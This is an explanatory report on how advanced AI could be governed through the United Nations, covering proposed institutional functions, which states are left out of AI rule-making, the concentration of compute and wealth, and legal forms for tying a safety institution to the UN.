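# Governing advanced AI through the United Nations, and how states left out of rule-making could be represented

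## What an international AI safety institution would do, and which states are left out

An international AI safety institution is a body that several states create to assess, set rules for or inspect advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time (also called frontier models). Most versions are still proposals. The case for one begins with the fact that a company trains a model in one country, people everywhere use or misuse it, and no government's law reaches far past its own border. The United Nations is the obvious home for such a body because almost every state is a member, but the General Assembly, where all members sit, can make recommendations to states and mostly cannot bind them. Governments have written many of the best-known international texts on AI in smaller groups, without most of the world's states.

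### The jobs such an institution would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that are a common starting point for sorting the proposals. Four concern research and technology: doing safety research, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping regulators apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. The paper then sorts the eight functions into four hypothetical organizations, each with real precedents. Five of its eleven authors worked for, or had a contract with, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such an institution would oversee.

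Ho and colleagues proposed a commission to assess the science, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments nominate experts to the IPCC, the experts review published research, and scientists and government delegates then approve the key documents line by line. Any amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. This model is hard to copy for AI because there is much less research to review. The IPCC's latest assessment at the time drew on 14,000 papers and had 234 authors from 66 states, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and experts disagreed about basic matters. Ho and colleagues also suspected that broad political representation would make consensus harder to reach, so giving every region a seat might conflict with producing good science.

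A governance organization would set standards and carry out inspections. Its precedents are the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Inspection could take three forms, each harder to agree on than the last. In the mildest, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter form, the organization would check whether each country's regulator follows good practice, as ICAO does for aviation. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centers and visit them, roughly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. The organization would also have to write standards faster than international bodies usually do, and to keep deciding which models count as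 advanced, since last year's frontier model may already be obsolete and in wide use.

A partnership modeled on Gavi, which pools money and negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, would share AI's benefits by buying or building systems for societies that commercial developers serve badly. Ho and colleagues questioned how much access would achieve without education, infrastructure and local firms able to use the technology. They also worried that once many people have a general-purpose model, it could be used for harm as well as good. Their last institutional model was a joint research project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with its own computing power and access to companies' AI models. Companies might refuse that access to protect trade secrets, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

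In the same year, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 47 proposals under seven headings, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). One heading, stabilization and emergency response, has no counterpart among the eight functions.

The jobs also differ in how much authority they need. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, ranks them by "hardness", from horizon scanning and building scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. The UN Secretary-General set up this expert group in October 2023, and it had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People who commented on its interim report thought that states would need treaty obligations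 before any institution could verify or enforce compliance, and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers over AI as a technology. The group's recommendations stayed mostly near the soft end: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for standards, a network for training officials, a fund, a framework for data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat. Even so, Chesterman (2026), who had been the group's principal researcher, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024 did not want an ambitious design and had little money for one.

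### What the UN's main organs can and cannot do

Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and important questions need two thirds of those present and voting. Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations, which states are free to ignore. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's internal affairs, such as the regular budget, elections to other organs and the admission of new members, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*. So the Assembly can create and fund a panel of experts or a forum, but it cannot order a state to regulate a company or a company to submit a model for testing. The Security Council can bind every member when it acts on threats to peace. It has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act, and on matters of substance any of the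 five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each block any rule the Council tried to impose on them. The Secretary-General, whom the Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation, can convene meetings, commission advice, propose frameworks and warn the Council of a danger, but cannot make rules for states.

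### Not invited, unable, unwilling

A non-participating state has no part in making a rule or running an institution. That can happen for quite different reasons.

States outside the Group of Seven (G7), a club of wealthy industrial democracies, had no seat among the ministers who issued its 2023 statement on AI. The G7's wider process on AI is open to outside supporters, but supporting a text is a poor substitute for drafting it. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) object to including poorer countries only on the sidelines or as signatories to agreements that others have written.

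Other governments would be welcome but lack the means to take part. Okolo and Raji describe the Pacific island states, where isolation, weak infrastructure and dependence on tourism lead governments to put basic digital services first. None of these states had a standalone framework for governing AI in 2025, though Fiji planned to write one by 2027. Other poor countries face similar shortages. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. He added that many countries also cannot test models developed elsewhere (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

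Some governments could take part but choose not to. When the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a global framework for AI risk in November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing showed any sign of commitment, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper cited Gill and the researcher Renata Dwan, who noted that neither country had backed earlier central safety initiatives. Gill has a stake in the argument because he helped to organize the meeting at which Guterres spoke. Refusal also isn't necessarily permanent, since the United States had joined all the initiatives that the UN's advisory group counted in 2024.

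States are left out for different reasons, which call for different remedies. An invitation does little for a ministry with no one to send, and neither an invitation nor money will persuade a great power that prefers not to be bound. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same state.

### The 2024 count: 7 states in everything, 118 in nothing

In its 2024 report, the UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of them, and only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven.

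The initiatives were these:

- the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the Group of 20 large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union (2022–2024)
- the Ministerial Declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum (2022)
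- the G7 Ministers' Statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024).

The advisory body called this a sample. It included prominent interregional initiatives from outside the UN and left out purely regional ones. It counted a state as a party if the state had endorsed the relevant document, but not merely for belonging to the European Union or the African Union.

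Between the two extremes, 2 states were party to six of the initiatives, 5 to five, 7 to four, 10 to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. Nearly all the states that were party to none were in three of the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
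| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

Because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by the G7's own ministers, no eighth state could have joined them all, and the "7" was almost certain in advance. The "118" is more reliable, but it depends on leaving out the UN's own texts. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, and adding it to the sample would have cut the number to zero. The count measures absence from the selective groups that did much of the early drafting. Later retellings omit this qualification. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the seven countries as parties to all the significant global initiatives, without mentioning a sample.

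Being a party to a treaty is also a poor measure of influence over it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention, but none of them was among its 16 signatories by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji.

The Bletchley Declaration, reproduced in Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, deals more directly with advanced AI than any other text in the sample. The 28 nations that supported it at a British summit in November 2023 recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They said that developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They promised to cooperate through "existing international fora" and further summits, support a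 network of research on frontier safety, and bring in more countries, but they created no new body or binding duty. Developing countries appear mainly as recipients of help with building AI capacity.

The advisory body accepted that starting with a few states made sense while governments were still experimenting, but it objected to keeping the group small. It argued that rules on a borderless technology need wide adherence to work, and that subjects important to absent regions, such as access to computing power or the use of AI in armed conflict, get little room on the agenda. Ho and colleagues weighed the question differently, arguing that urgent risks may call for a small group of capable states first, although that group may struggle to recruit others once it has settled its rules. Both arguments can be right, in which case the hard part is expanding the group.

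### What has changed since the count

Participation has grown a great deal, at least on paper. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in India in February 2026. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), bringing the total to 89 countries and two international organizations. More than three times as many countries have joined as endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Older groups have grown less. The OECD principles had 47 adhering governments in 2025, only nine of them from outside the OECD, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

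The largest change came in July 2026 with the first Global Dialogue, the UN's recurring meeting on AI governance. All 193 member states took part, a first for an international AI forum, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because it would leave 82 countries with earlier experience, fewer than had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. In addition, 49 members of the African Union had endorsed their own declaration on AI in 2025. Guterres probably meant something narrower, such as cross-regional talks on AI governance.

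States also agree more widely on sharing AI's benefits than on safety and control. The New Delhi text stresses that all of humanity should share in those benefits. By late November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, and 18 heads of state and government had backed that month's Paris Call for AI Security. These smaller initiatives may yet grow, but so far only a minority of states have backed texts centered on safety and control.

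### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The Bletchley summit met in November 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024. In September 2024 the UN advisory body published its count, and member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, replaced "safety" in its title with "action". In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel of 40 experts. The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026. In July 2026 the Global Dialogue met in Geneva, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated, was founded in Shanghai, outside the UN. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage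 AI risks worldwide* (2026).

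## Whether AI concentrates wealth and power in a few states

States left out of rule-making have more to lose if AI's profits and power are concentrating elsewhere. At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that inequality between countries will grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stays in a few wealthy regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She is largely right about development, since the computing power and leading companies are overwhelmingly American, with China second. AI use is much more widespread, although rich countries lead there too. So far, there are only rough projections of how AI will affect the income gap between countries.

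### Who has the computing power

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers (large clusters of specialized chips used to train and run models). China had 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent. Model production was less concentrated, with US institutions producing 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13.

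*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares for March 2025, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, with caveats that people usually omit when they repeat the numbers. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though its compilers still think the country shares are about right because they checked them against other data. The size of the US lead also depends on how performance is measured. The 75-to-15 split, a ratio of five to one, compares machines at the same numerical precision. When each chip is measured at the lowest precision it supports, the US systems equaled 850,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the Chinese systems 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

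A computing cluster's location is a poor guide to who controls it or gets to use it. A company in Lagos can rent time on a cluster in Virginia, and a cluster in one country may belong to a company from another. China looks much weaker when chips are counted by owner rather than by location, as in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

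That 5 percent leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to perhaps 8 to 10 percent.

Total compute is also a rough measure of who can build advanced AI, because most of it probably goes to other work, as Epoch AI points out. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is under a tenth of the world's total if Google's 5 million are a quarter. So a country with few chips can train strong models if it puts enough of them into one project. This may help explain how China produced a third of the notable models with such a small share of the hardware.

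None of these corrections helps poor countries much. In 2024 the United States hosted half of the world's secure internet servers, other high-income countries 41 percent, and all remaining countries 9 percent, according to the World Bank. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. These servers mostly handle ordinary web traffic, so the figures reflect general digital infrastructure more than AI.

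Investment is likely to extend the US lead. The United Nations panel put capital spending by the same five US companies at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026, about three times what the rest of the world spends. Sales are even more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for $72 billion of the $73 billion in annualized revenue across five specialist AI developers from the United States, France and China. These figures exclude AI revenue at Google and other large companies.

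### Who uses AI

The widest comparison of AI use comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymized data on its own software and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's update.

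| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Over the whole period, AI use rose by about 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South, so the two grew at almost the same proportional rate. People in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI at the start and still are. Microsoft describes adoption in the North as growing more than twice as fast as in the South, and in early 2026 this was true in percentage points.

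Much of the difference in AI use comes from unequal internet access. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, against 66 percent in the South. Among people who are online, roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in early 2026. That gap is about 7 points, compared with 12 across the whole population. Cheaper connections and reliable electricity might therefore raise AI use as much as any AI policy.

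The measure has weaknesses, some of which Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* describes. One visit to any of 19 tools counts the same as daily use. Microsoft put use in China at 16.4 percent, but official Chinese statistics are far higher. Because China has so many people, correcting its figure could noticeably raise the South's average. "North" is also a loose label, since it includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the two countries with the highest use. The United States ranks only 21st, at 33 percent, so hosting the industry and using its products are separate advantages.

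### How the gains could flow to a few countries

The first mechanism is the high fixed cost of building advanced AI. Hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and the cost of the leading machine had been almost doubling every year. A developer spends that money before it has any customers. The $7 billion works out to $7 per user for a company with a billion users and $700 per user for one with ten million. The company with the most customers can therefore charge less, or keep more profit and invest it in the next machine. Okolo and Raji also describe a cycle in which rich companies attract researchers, then more funding, then more researchers, and they cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad.

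Speed matters more to the returns on a data center than energy prices or tax breaks, according to a model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In its example, opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, or over 5 percent of its value. Opening a year earlier would justify paying at least double the US price of power. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model. A poor country hoping to attract data centers with cheap land and hydropower would do badly if it had a long queue for grid connections, though its government could shorten the queue.

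Profits and taxes are harder to trace. Suppose a firm in a developing country pays a clerk $10,000 a year, of which the state takes $2,000 in tax, and then replaces the clerk with a foreign AI service costing $3,000. The firm's profit rises by $7,000. A 25 percent profit tax recovers $1,750 of the lost $2,000, and the country's income falls by $3,000 unless the clerk finds other work. If the supplier has little competition and charges $9,000 instead, the firm gains only $1,000, the treasury recovers $250, and $9,000 goes abroad. Most of the damage in this example comes from the supplier's power to set prices.

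AI could plausibly concentrate wealth and power in a few states. The United Nations panel reports that the three largest suppliers of cloud computing and of access to general-purpose models hold over 60 percent of each market, and warns that even firms outside the AI industry must pay the resulting rents. *Position* (2026), which favors taxing AI use, adds that only countries hosting the chips and the model companies can decide how to tax them. A tax on use would also give the customer's country a share.

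States depend on foreign suppliers for chips as well as models. At several steps of chip production, one company has 80 percent or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. A government that builds its own data center therefore still needs chips from abroad, and the United States has already restricted their export to China. For a small state, this dependence is a supply risk and also a reason to hesitate before opposing a supplier's government on other issues.

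Cheap labor has been a route out of poverty because foreign companies move work to where people will do it for less. The work brings in export earnings and teaches workers skills, and some of them start firms that do more valuable work. If software can do the same job for less than the lowest wage, foreign companies have no reason to move it. Korinek and Stiglitz made this argument in 2021, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes it as a warning that AI could reverse development strategies built on low labor costs. The poorest countries may feel this least at first, since fewer of their jobs consist of tasks that AI can do, but they also have less of the infrastructure their workers would need to become more productive with AI. Middle-income countries that sell call-center and back-office services have more to lose.

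The last mechanism is restricted access to the strongest models. In April 2026 developers gave selected organizations early access to models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that were unusually good at finding software flaws, and withheld them from the public. People without access also benefited. The maker of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, which made everyone who updates Firefox safer. But none of the selected organizations had a particular reason to check the software of, for example, a bank in Barbados. The United Nations panel expects national security concerns to keep restricting access to the most powerful models.

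### How large the income gap might become

Few published numbers compare countries directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, cites an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The reason given is that high-income countries have skilled workers and strong digital infrastructure, so they are likely to benefit sooner.

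"Twice as much" could mean a little or a lot, depending on the size of the effect, and economists disagree about that by a factor of ten or more. The United Nations panel collected the main forecasts:

- Conservative estimates have AI adding less than 1 percent to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) over ten years.
- Intermediate estimates have gross domestic product 5 to 7 percent higher after ten years.
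- A scenario of full automation has output rising about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labor's share of income drops from around 60 percent toward zero once machines do more than about 80 percent of tasks.

Forecasts from a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and expert forecasters fall well short of the last scenario. Economists' median forecast for US productivity growth was 1.2 percent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 percent if AI advances rapidly. The disagreement was mostly about how labor markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance.

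To combine the two kinds of estimate, suppose AI makes advanced economies 6 percent richer over ten years and low-income countries 3 percent richer. A country that was 20 times as rich as another would then be 20.6 times as rich. Both would be better off, and the gap would grow by less than most people would notice. But if full automation shrinks wages toward nothing as a share of income, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines, and a country whose people live by wages would depend on what it could tax or what others chose to give it. The case for alarm about income therefore rests mainly on AI replacing most human work. The pace of AI in 2026 makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was when economists made the conservative estimates.

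All these forecasts rest on research that deals mostly with the United States, Europe, large firms and formal jobs, but about two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. Early results conflict even among rich countries. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15 percent in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. When two rich countries differ this much, a single estimate for all low-income countries deserves little confidence.

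### What spreads the gains

Falling prices work against concentration. As better models appear, developers usually charge less for the abilities earlier models already had, and drafting a letter or explaining a crop disease doesn't require the newest model. Lower prices do less for a country that wants to earn money from AI, since it is still buying the technology from others.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models. A ministry can keep sensitive data in the country, and the developer cannot cut off access later. Local engineers can tune the model to a language that the original developer neglected. The United Nations panel considers these real gains in independence, but with a serious drawback, because users can also remove the safeguards and the developer cannot see or stop misuse.

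Some poorer countries are adopting AI quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using it rose by 31 percent in Laos and by about 25 percent in both Vietnam and Cambodia, according to Microsoft, which attributes the growth partly to better performance in local languages. These increases are relative to each country's starting share, which was often low. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) reported that the share of people using AI reached 23.1 percent in South Africa, above the world average of 17.8 percent. Still, twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest were in Asia, and none was in Africa.

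Health care offers the clearest evidence that using AI can benefit a country. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and saved the sight of thousands. The screening worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, drew the general lesson in UN News' *‘The science is here’* that AI brings benefits where institutions, skills and data already exist, and that elsewhere it can displace workers and deepen dependence.

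The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that countries outside the United States and China could train competitive models within a few years if they pooled their chips and researchers. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, such countries. That count overstates the available talent because it includes people who left long ago for California. The Initiative also concedes that keeping up would probably take far more investment. Such a coalition would draw its chips mostly from Europe and other fairly rich places, so it could create a third leading power without changing much for poorer countries such as Laos.

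### States or companies

Guterres said at Bridgetown that power used to shift from one country to another, but that states and public institutions are now losing it to "a small number of companies and persons", allAfrica reported. The data support him on ownership. Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025 in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Private firms produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. Five companies raised their share of world AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

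States have not all lost power equally. The US government has stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, at considerable cost to Nvidia, so it still has a great deal of power over the company. Barbados has no such power. Mottley said at the summit that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in her country, and that the right to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of buying it. The United States could write that condition into law, but a small state has to hope that the seller agrees to it. Even most wealthy governments lack the technical staff to understand what the companies are building, which weakens their position.

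The two kinds of concentration also need different remedies. Splitting up the five companies would leave the resulting firms in the United States, and building data centers in more countries would still leave the companies in charge of much of what goes into them. According to Epoch AI, "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support to have their own computing power, made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them. A country can also gain AI capacity without gaining much control over it. McNeil (2026) observes in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that a national data center may run Nvidia chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models.

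McNeil goes further and blames the UN itself. He thinks that by urging every country to adopt AI quickly, and by relying on large technology firms for money, computing power and training, the UN strengthens the companies whose dominance it criticizes. His concern about dependence is reasonable, but his remedy is to redistribute control over the infrastructure, which would need powers he admits the UN lacks. A country that waits for that would go without useful tools.

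### Whether safety rules would protect the leaders

An international AI safety institution might worsen this concentration. Suppose it requires a license for each advanced model, and the review costs $20 million. That would be 0.3 percent of what a developer with $7 billion of hardware has already spent, but a newcomer with $100 million would lose a fifth of its money before selling anything. Established companies also have lawyers, safety teams and contacts in government, and they can help write requirements that match what they already do. This concern is plausible, since people with ties to such companies helped write Ho and colleagues' list of functions.

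Limits on who may build advanced AI would be harsher still. If an institution capped computing power or fixed the number of licenses, it would lock in the ranking of states at the time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar by letting five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members agreed never to acquire any. That may be tolerable for a weapon, but states would give up much more by forgoing a technology that might also run their hospitals and factories.

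The simplest reply is that the concentration arose without any such institution. No developer needed an international license in 2025, yet only 13 of 107 notable models came from outside the United States and China. The main barrier is the cost of chips, and a rule that covered only developers who have already spent billions would add little to it. Companies also restrict access without regulation. They already decide who may use their strongest models, as they did with Mythos, and they design most of the safety tests for their own models. Independent testing would take away some of that control. Countries with weak defenses against cyberattacks and fraud would also gain more than most from safer models, wherever the models came from.

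This reply depends on where the threshold is set, and every option has a drawback. About 3,500 H100 chips could match the leading AI supercomputer of June 2019, and the leader in March 2025 was about 57 times as powerful. A fixed limit set in 2019 would therefore now cover many modest projects, including those of latecomers in developing countries. A limit that rises with the frontier would exempt those projects, but it would also exempt systems with a dangerous ability once that ability could be developed with less computing power. Testing for the ability itself would cover those systems, but it would also cover latecomers.

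A ban on publishing the strongest open-weight models would reduce misuse, but it would also remove the only kind of advanced AI that a foreign supplier cannot withdraw. Developing countries could both gain and lose from a ban, because they depend most on open models and are least able to cope with attacks that use them.

Requiring the largest AI developers to submit to testing and report accidents would probably do very little to entrench them, but caps on compute, a fixed number of licenses and broad bans on open weights could entrench them a good deal. A state without its own AI industry might still accept such limits if the danger were serious enough. It would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the models it is not allowed to build, and a rule that any newcomer that passes the same tests as Google gets the same license.

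## Legal ways to tie a safety institution to the United Nations

A state that accepted limits on its own AI in return for access to other countries' models would want that bargain written into an institution where it has a vote. The UN can create or attach such an institution in several legal forms, and governments may soon have to choose one. The day after his Bridgetown speech in November 2026, António Guterres told the Security Council that his proposed framework should contain common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). "Framework" could mean anything from a resolution that doesn't bind states to a treaty that lets inspectors into data centers. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported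 that at Bridgetown he had also rejected a one-size-fits-all model for national rules, which suggests something looser than a world regulator.

### The available forms

| Form | Who must agree | Who pays | Who controls it | Who may join | How long one real case took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary body of the General Assembly | A majority of the Assembly, or two thirds on important questions | The UN budget and donors | The Assembly | All UN members have a say through the Assembly | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue: 11 months from promise to founding resolution |
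| Specialized agency | The states that ratify its treaty, then the UN's Economic and Social Council and the Assembly | Its members | Its members | Usually any UN member, and others by vote | World Health Organization: 21 months from signature to entry into force |
| Separate organization with a relationship agreement | The states that ratify its treaty, then the organization and the Assembly | Its members | Its members | Whoever the treaty admits | IAEA: 9 months from signature to entry into force, then under 4 months to its UN agreement |
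| Framework convention with protocols | The states that ratify the convention, and again for each protocol | The parties | A conference of the parties | Usually any state | Climate convention: 22 months from adoption to entry into force |
| Independent body with observer status or a cooperation agreement | Its founders, then the Assembly for observer status | Its founders and members | Its members | Whoever the founders admit | WAICO: 12 months from proposal to founding, outside the UN |

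The times are rough guides because they start at different points and mostly leave out the years of earlier talks. In every form, a state has to obey only the treaties it has accepted. The exception in UN law is a binding Security Council resolution, and founders cannot give a new organization the Council's power by writing it into the organization's treaty.

The General Assembly can act fastest because Article 22 of the Charter lets it set up whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary, and no parliament has to ratify anything. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue 11 months after member states promised them in the Global Digital Compact, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But the Assembly cannot give these organs powers it does not have, such as the power to make a state admit inspectors. A later majority can also close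 an organ or change its mandate.

A specialized agency is created by its own treaty. Article 57 of the Charter covers agencies with wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, negotiates the terms of the agency's link to the UN, and the General Assembly approves them. The agency has its own budget and can have considerable legal power over its members. For example, the World Health Organization's assembly can adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that opt out in time. An AI agency could use the same method to adopt rules on reporting serious accidents.

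A safety institution could start as a subsidiary body of the General Assembly and become a specialized agency later, but that change can be slow. The Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization as a subsidiary body in 1966. In April 1979, governments adopted a treaty to make it a specialized agency, and the treaty took effect in June 1985.

With a framework convention, states first agree on principles and a forum, and then negotiate detailed duties in separate protocols. The climate convention has a secretariat linked to the UN, but the parties decide its core budget and pay for it. Binding duties can come much later than the convention. The Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on emissions, took effect in February 2005, almost 13 years after governments adopted the climate convention, and the United States never ratified it. Governments moved faster on ozone, adopting a convention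 in 1985 and bringing its Montreal Protocol into force by January 1989. Few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and substitutes were on the way. Advanced AI is also made by few companies, but it has no harmless substitute.

The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, outside the UN. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes how its parties accept broad principles, carry them out through national law and meet in a conference of the parties. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs only five ratifications to enter into force. In October 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) still described it as awaiting ratification, although 18 countries and the European Union had signed it.

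Founders can set up an independent body without anyone's permission. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the organization existed a year later. The General Assembly can give such a body observer status, which lets it attend and usually speak but not vote, and the body's secretariat can agree with the UN's to share information. A closer tie can come much later, as it did for the International Organization for Migration, which worked outside the UN from 1951 and became a "related organization" by agreement in 2016. A coalition could therefore start an AI institution alone and attach it to the UN afterwards, but states that joined late would have to accept rules others wrote or try to reopen them.

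### The IAEA's tie to the UN

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They used the IAEA as a model for inspection and did not discuss how the new authority would relate to the UN.

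*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews writing that compares AI with nuclear technology and lists several objections to the comparison: AI develops faster than institutions respond, inspectors would find software hard to verify, and governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. These are problems for any inspecting body, inside or outside the UN, but they are separate from the IAEA's legal relationship with the UN, which is easier to copy.

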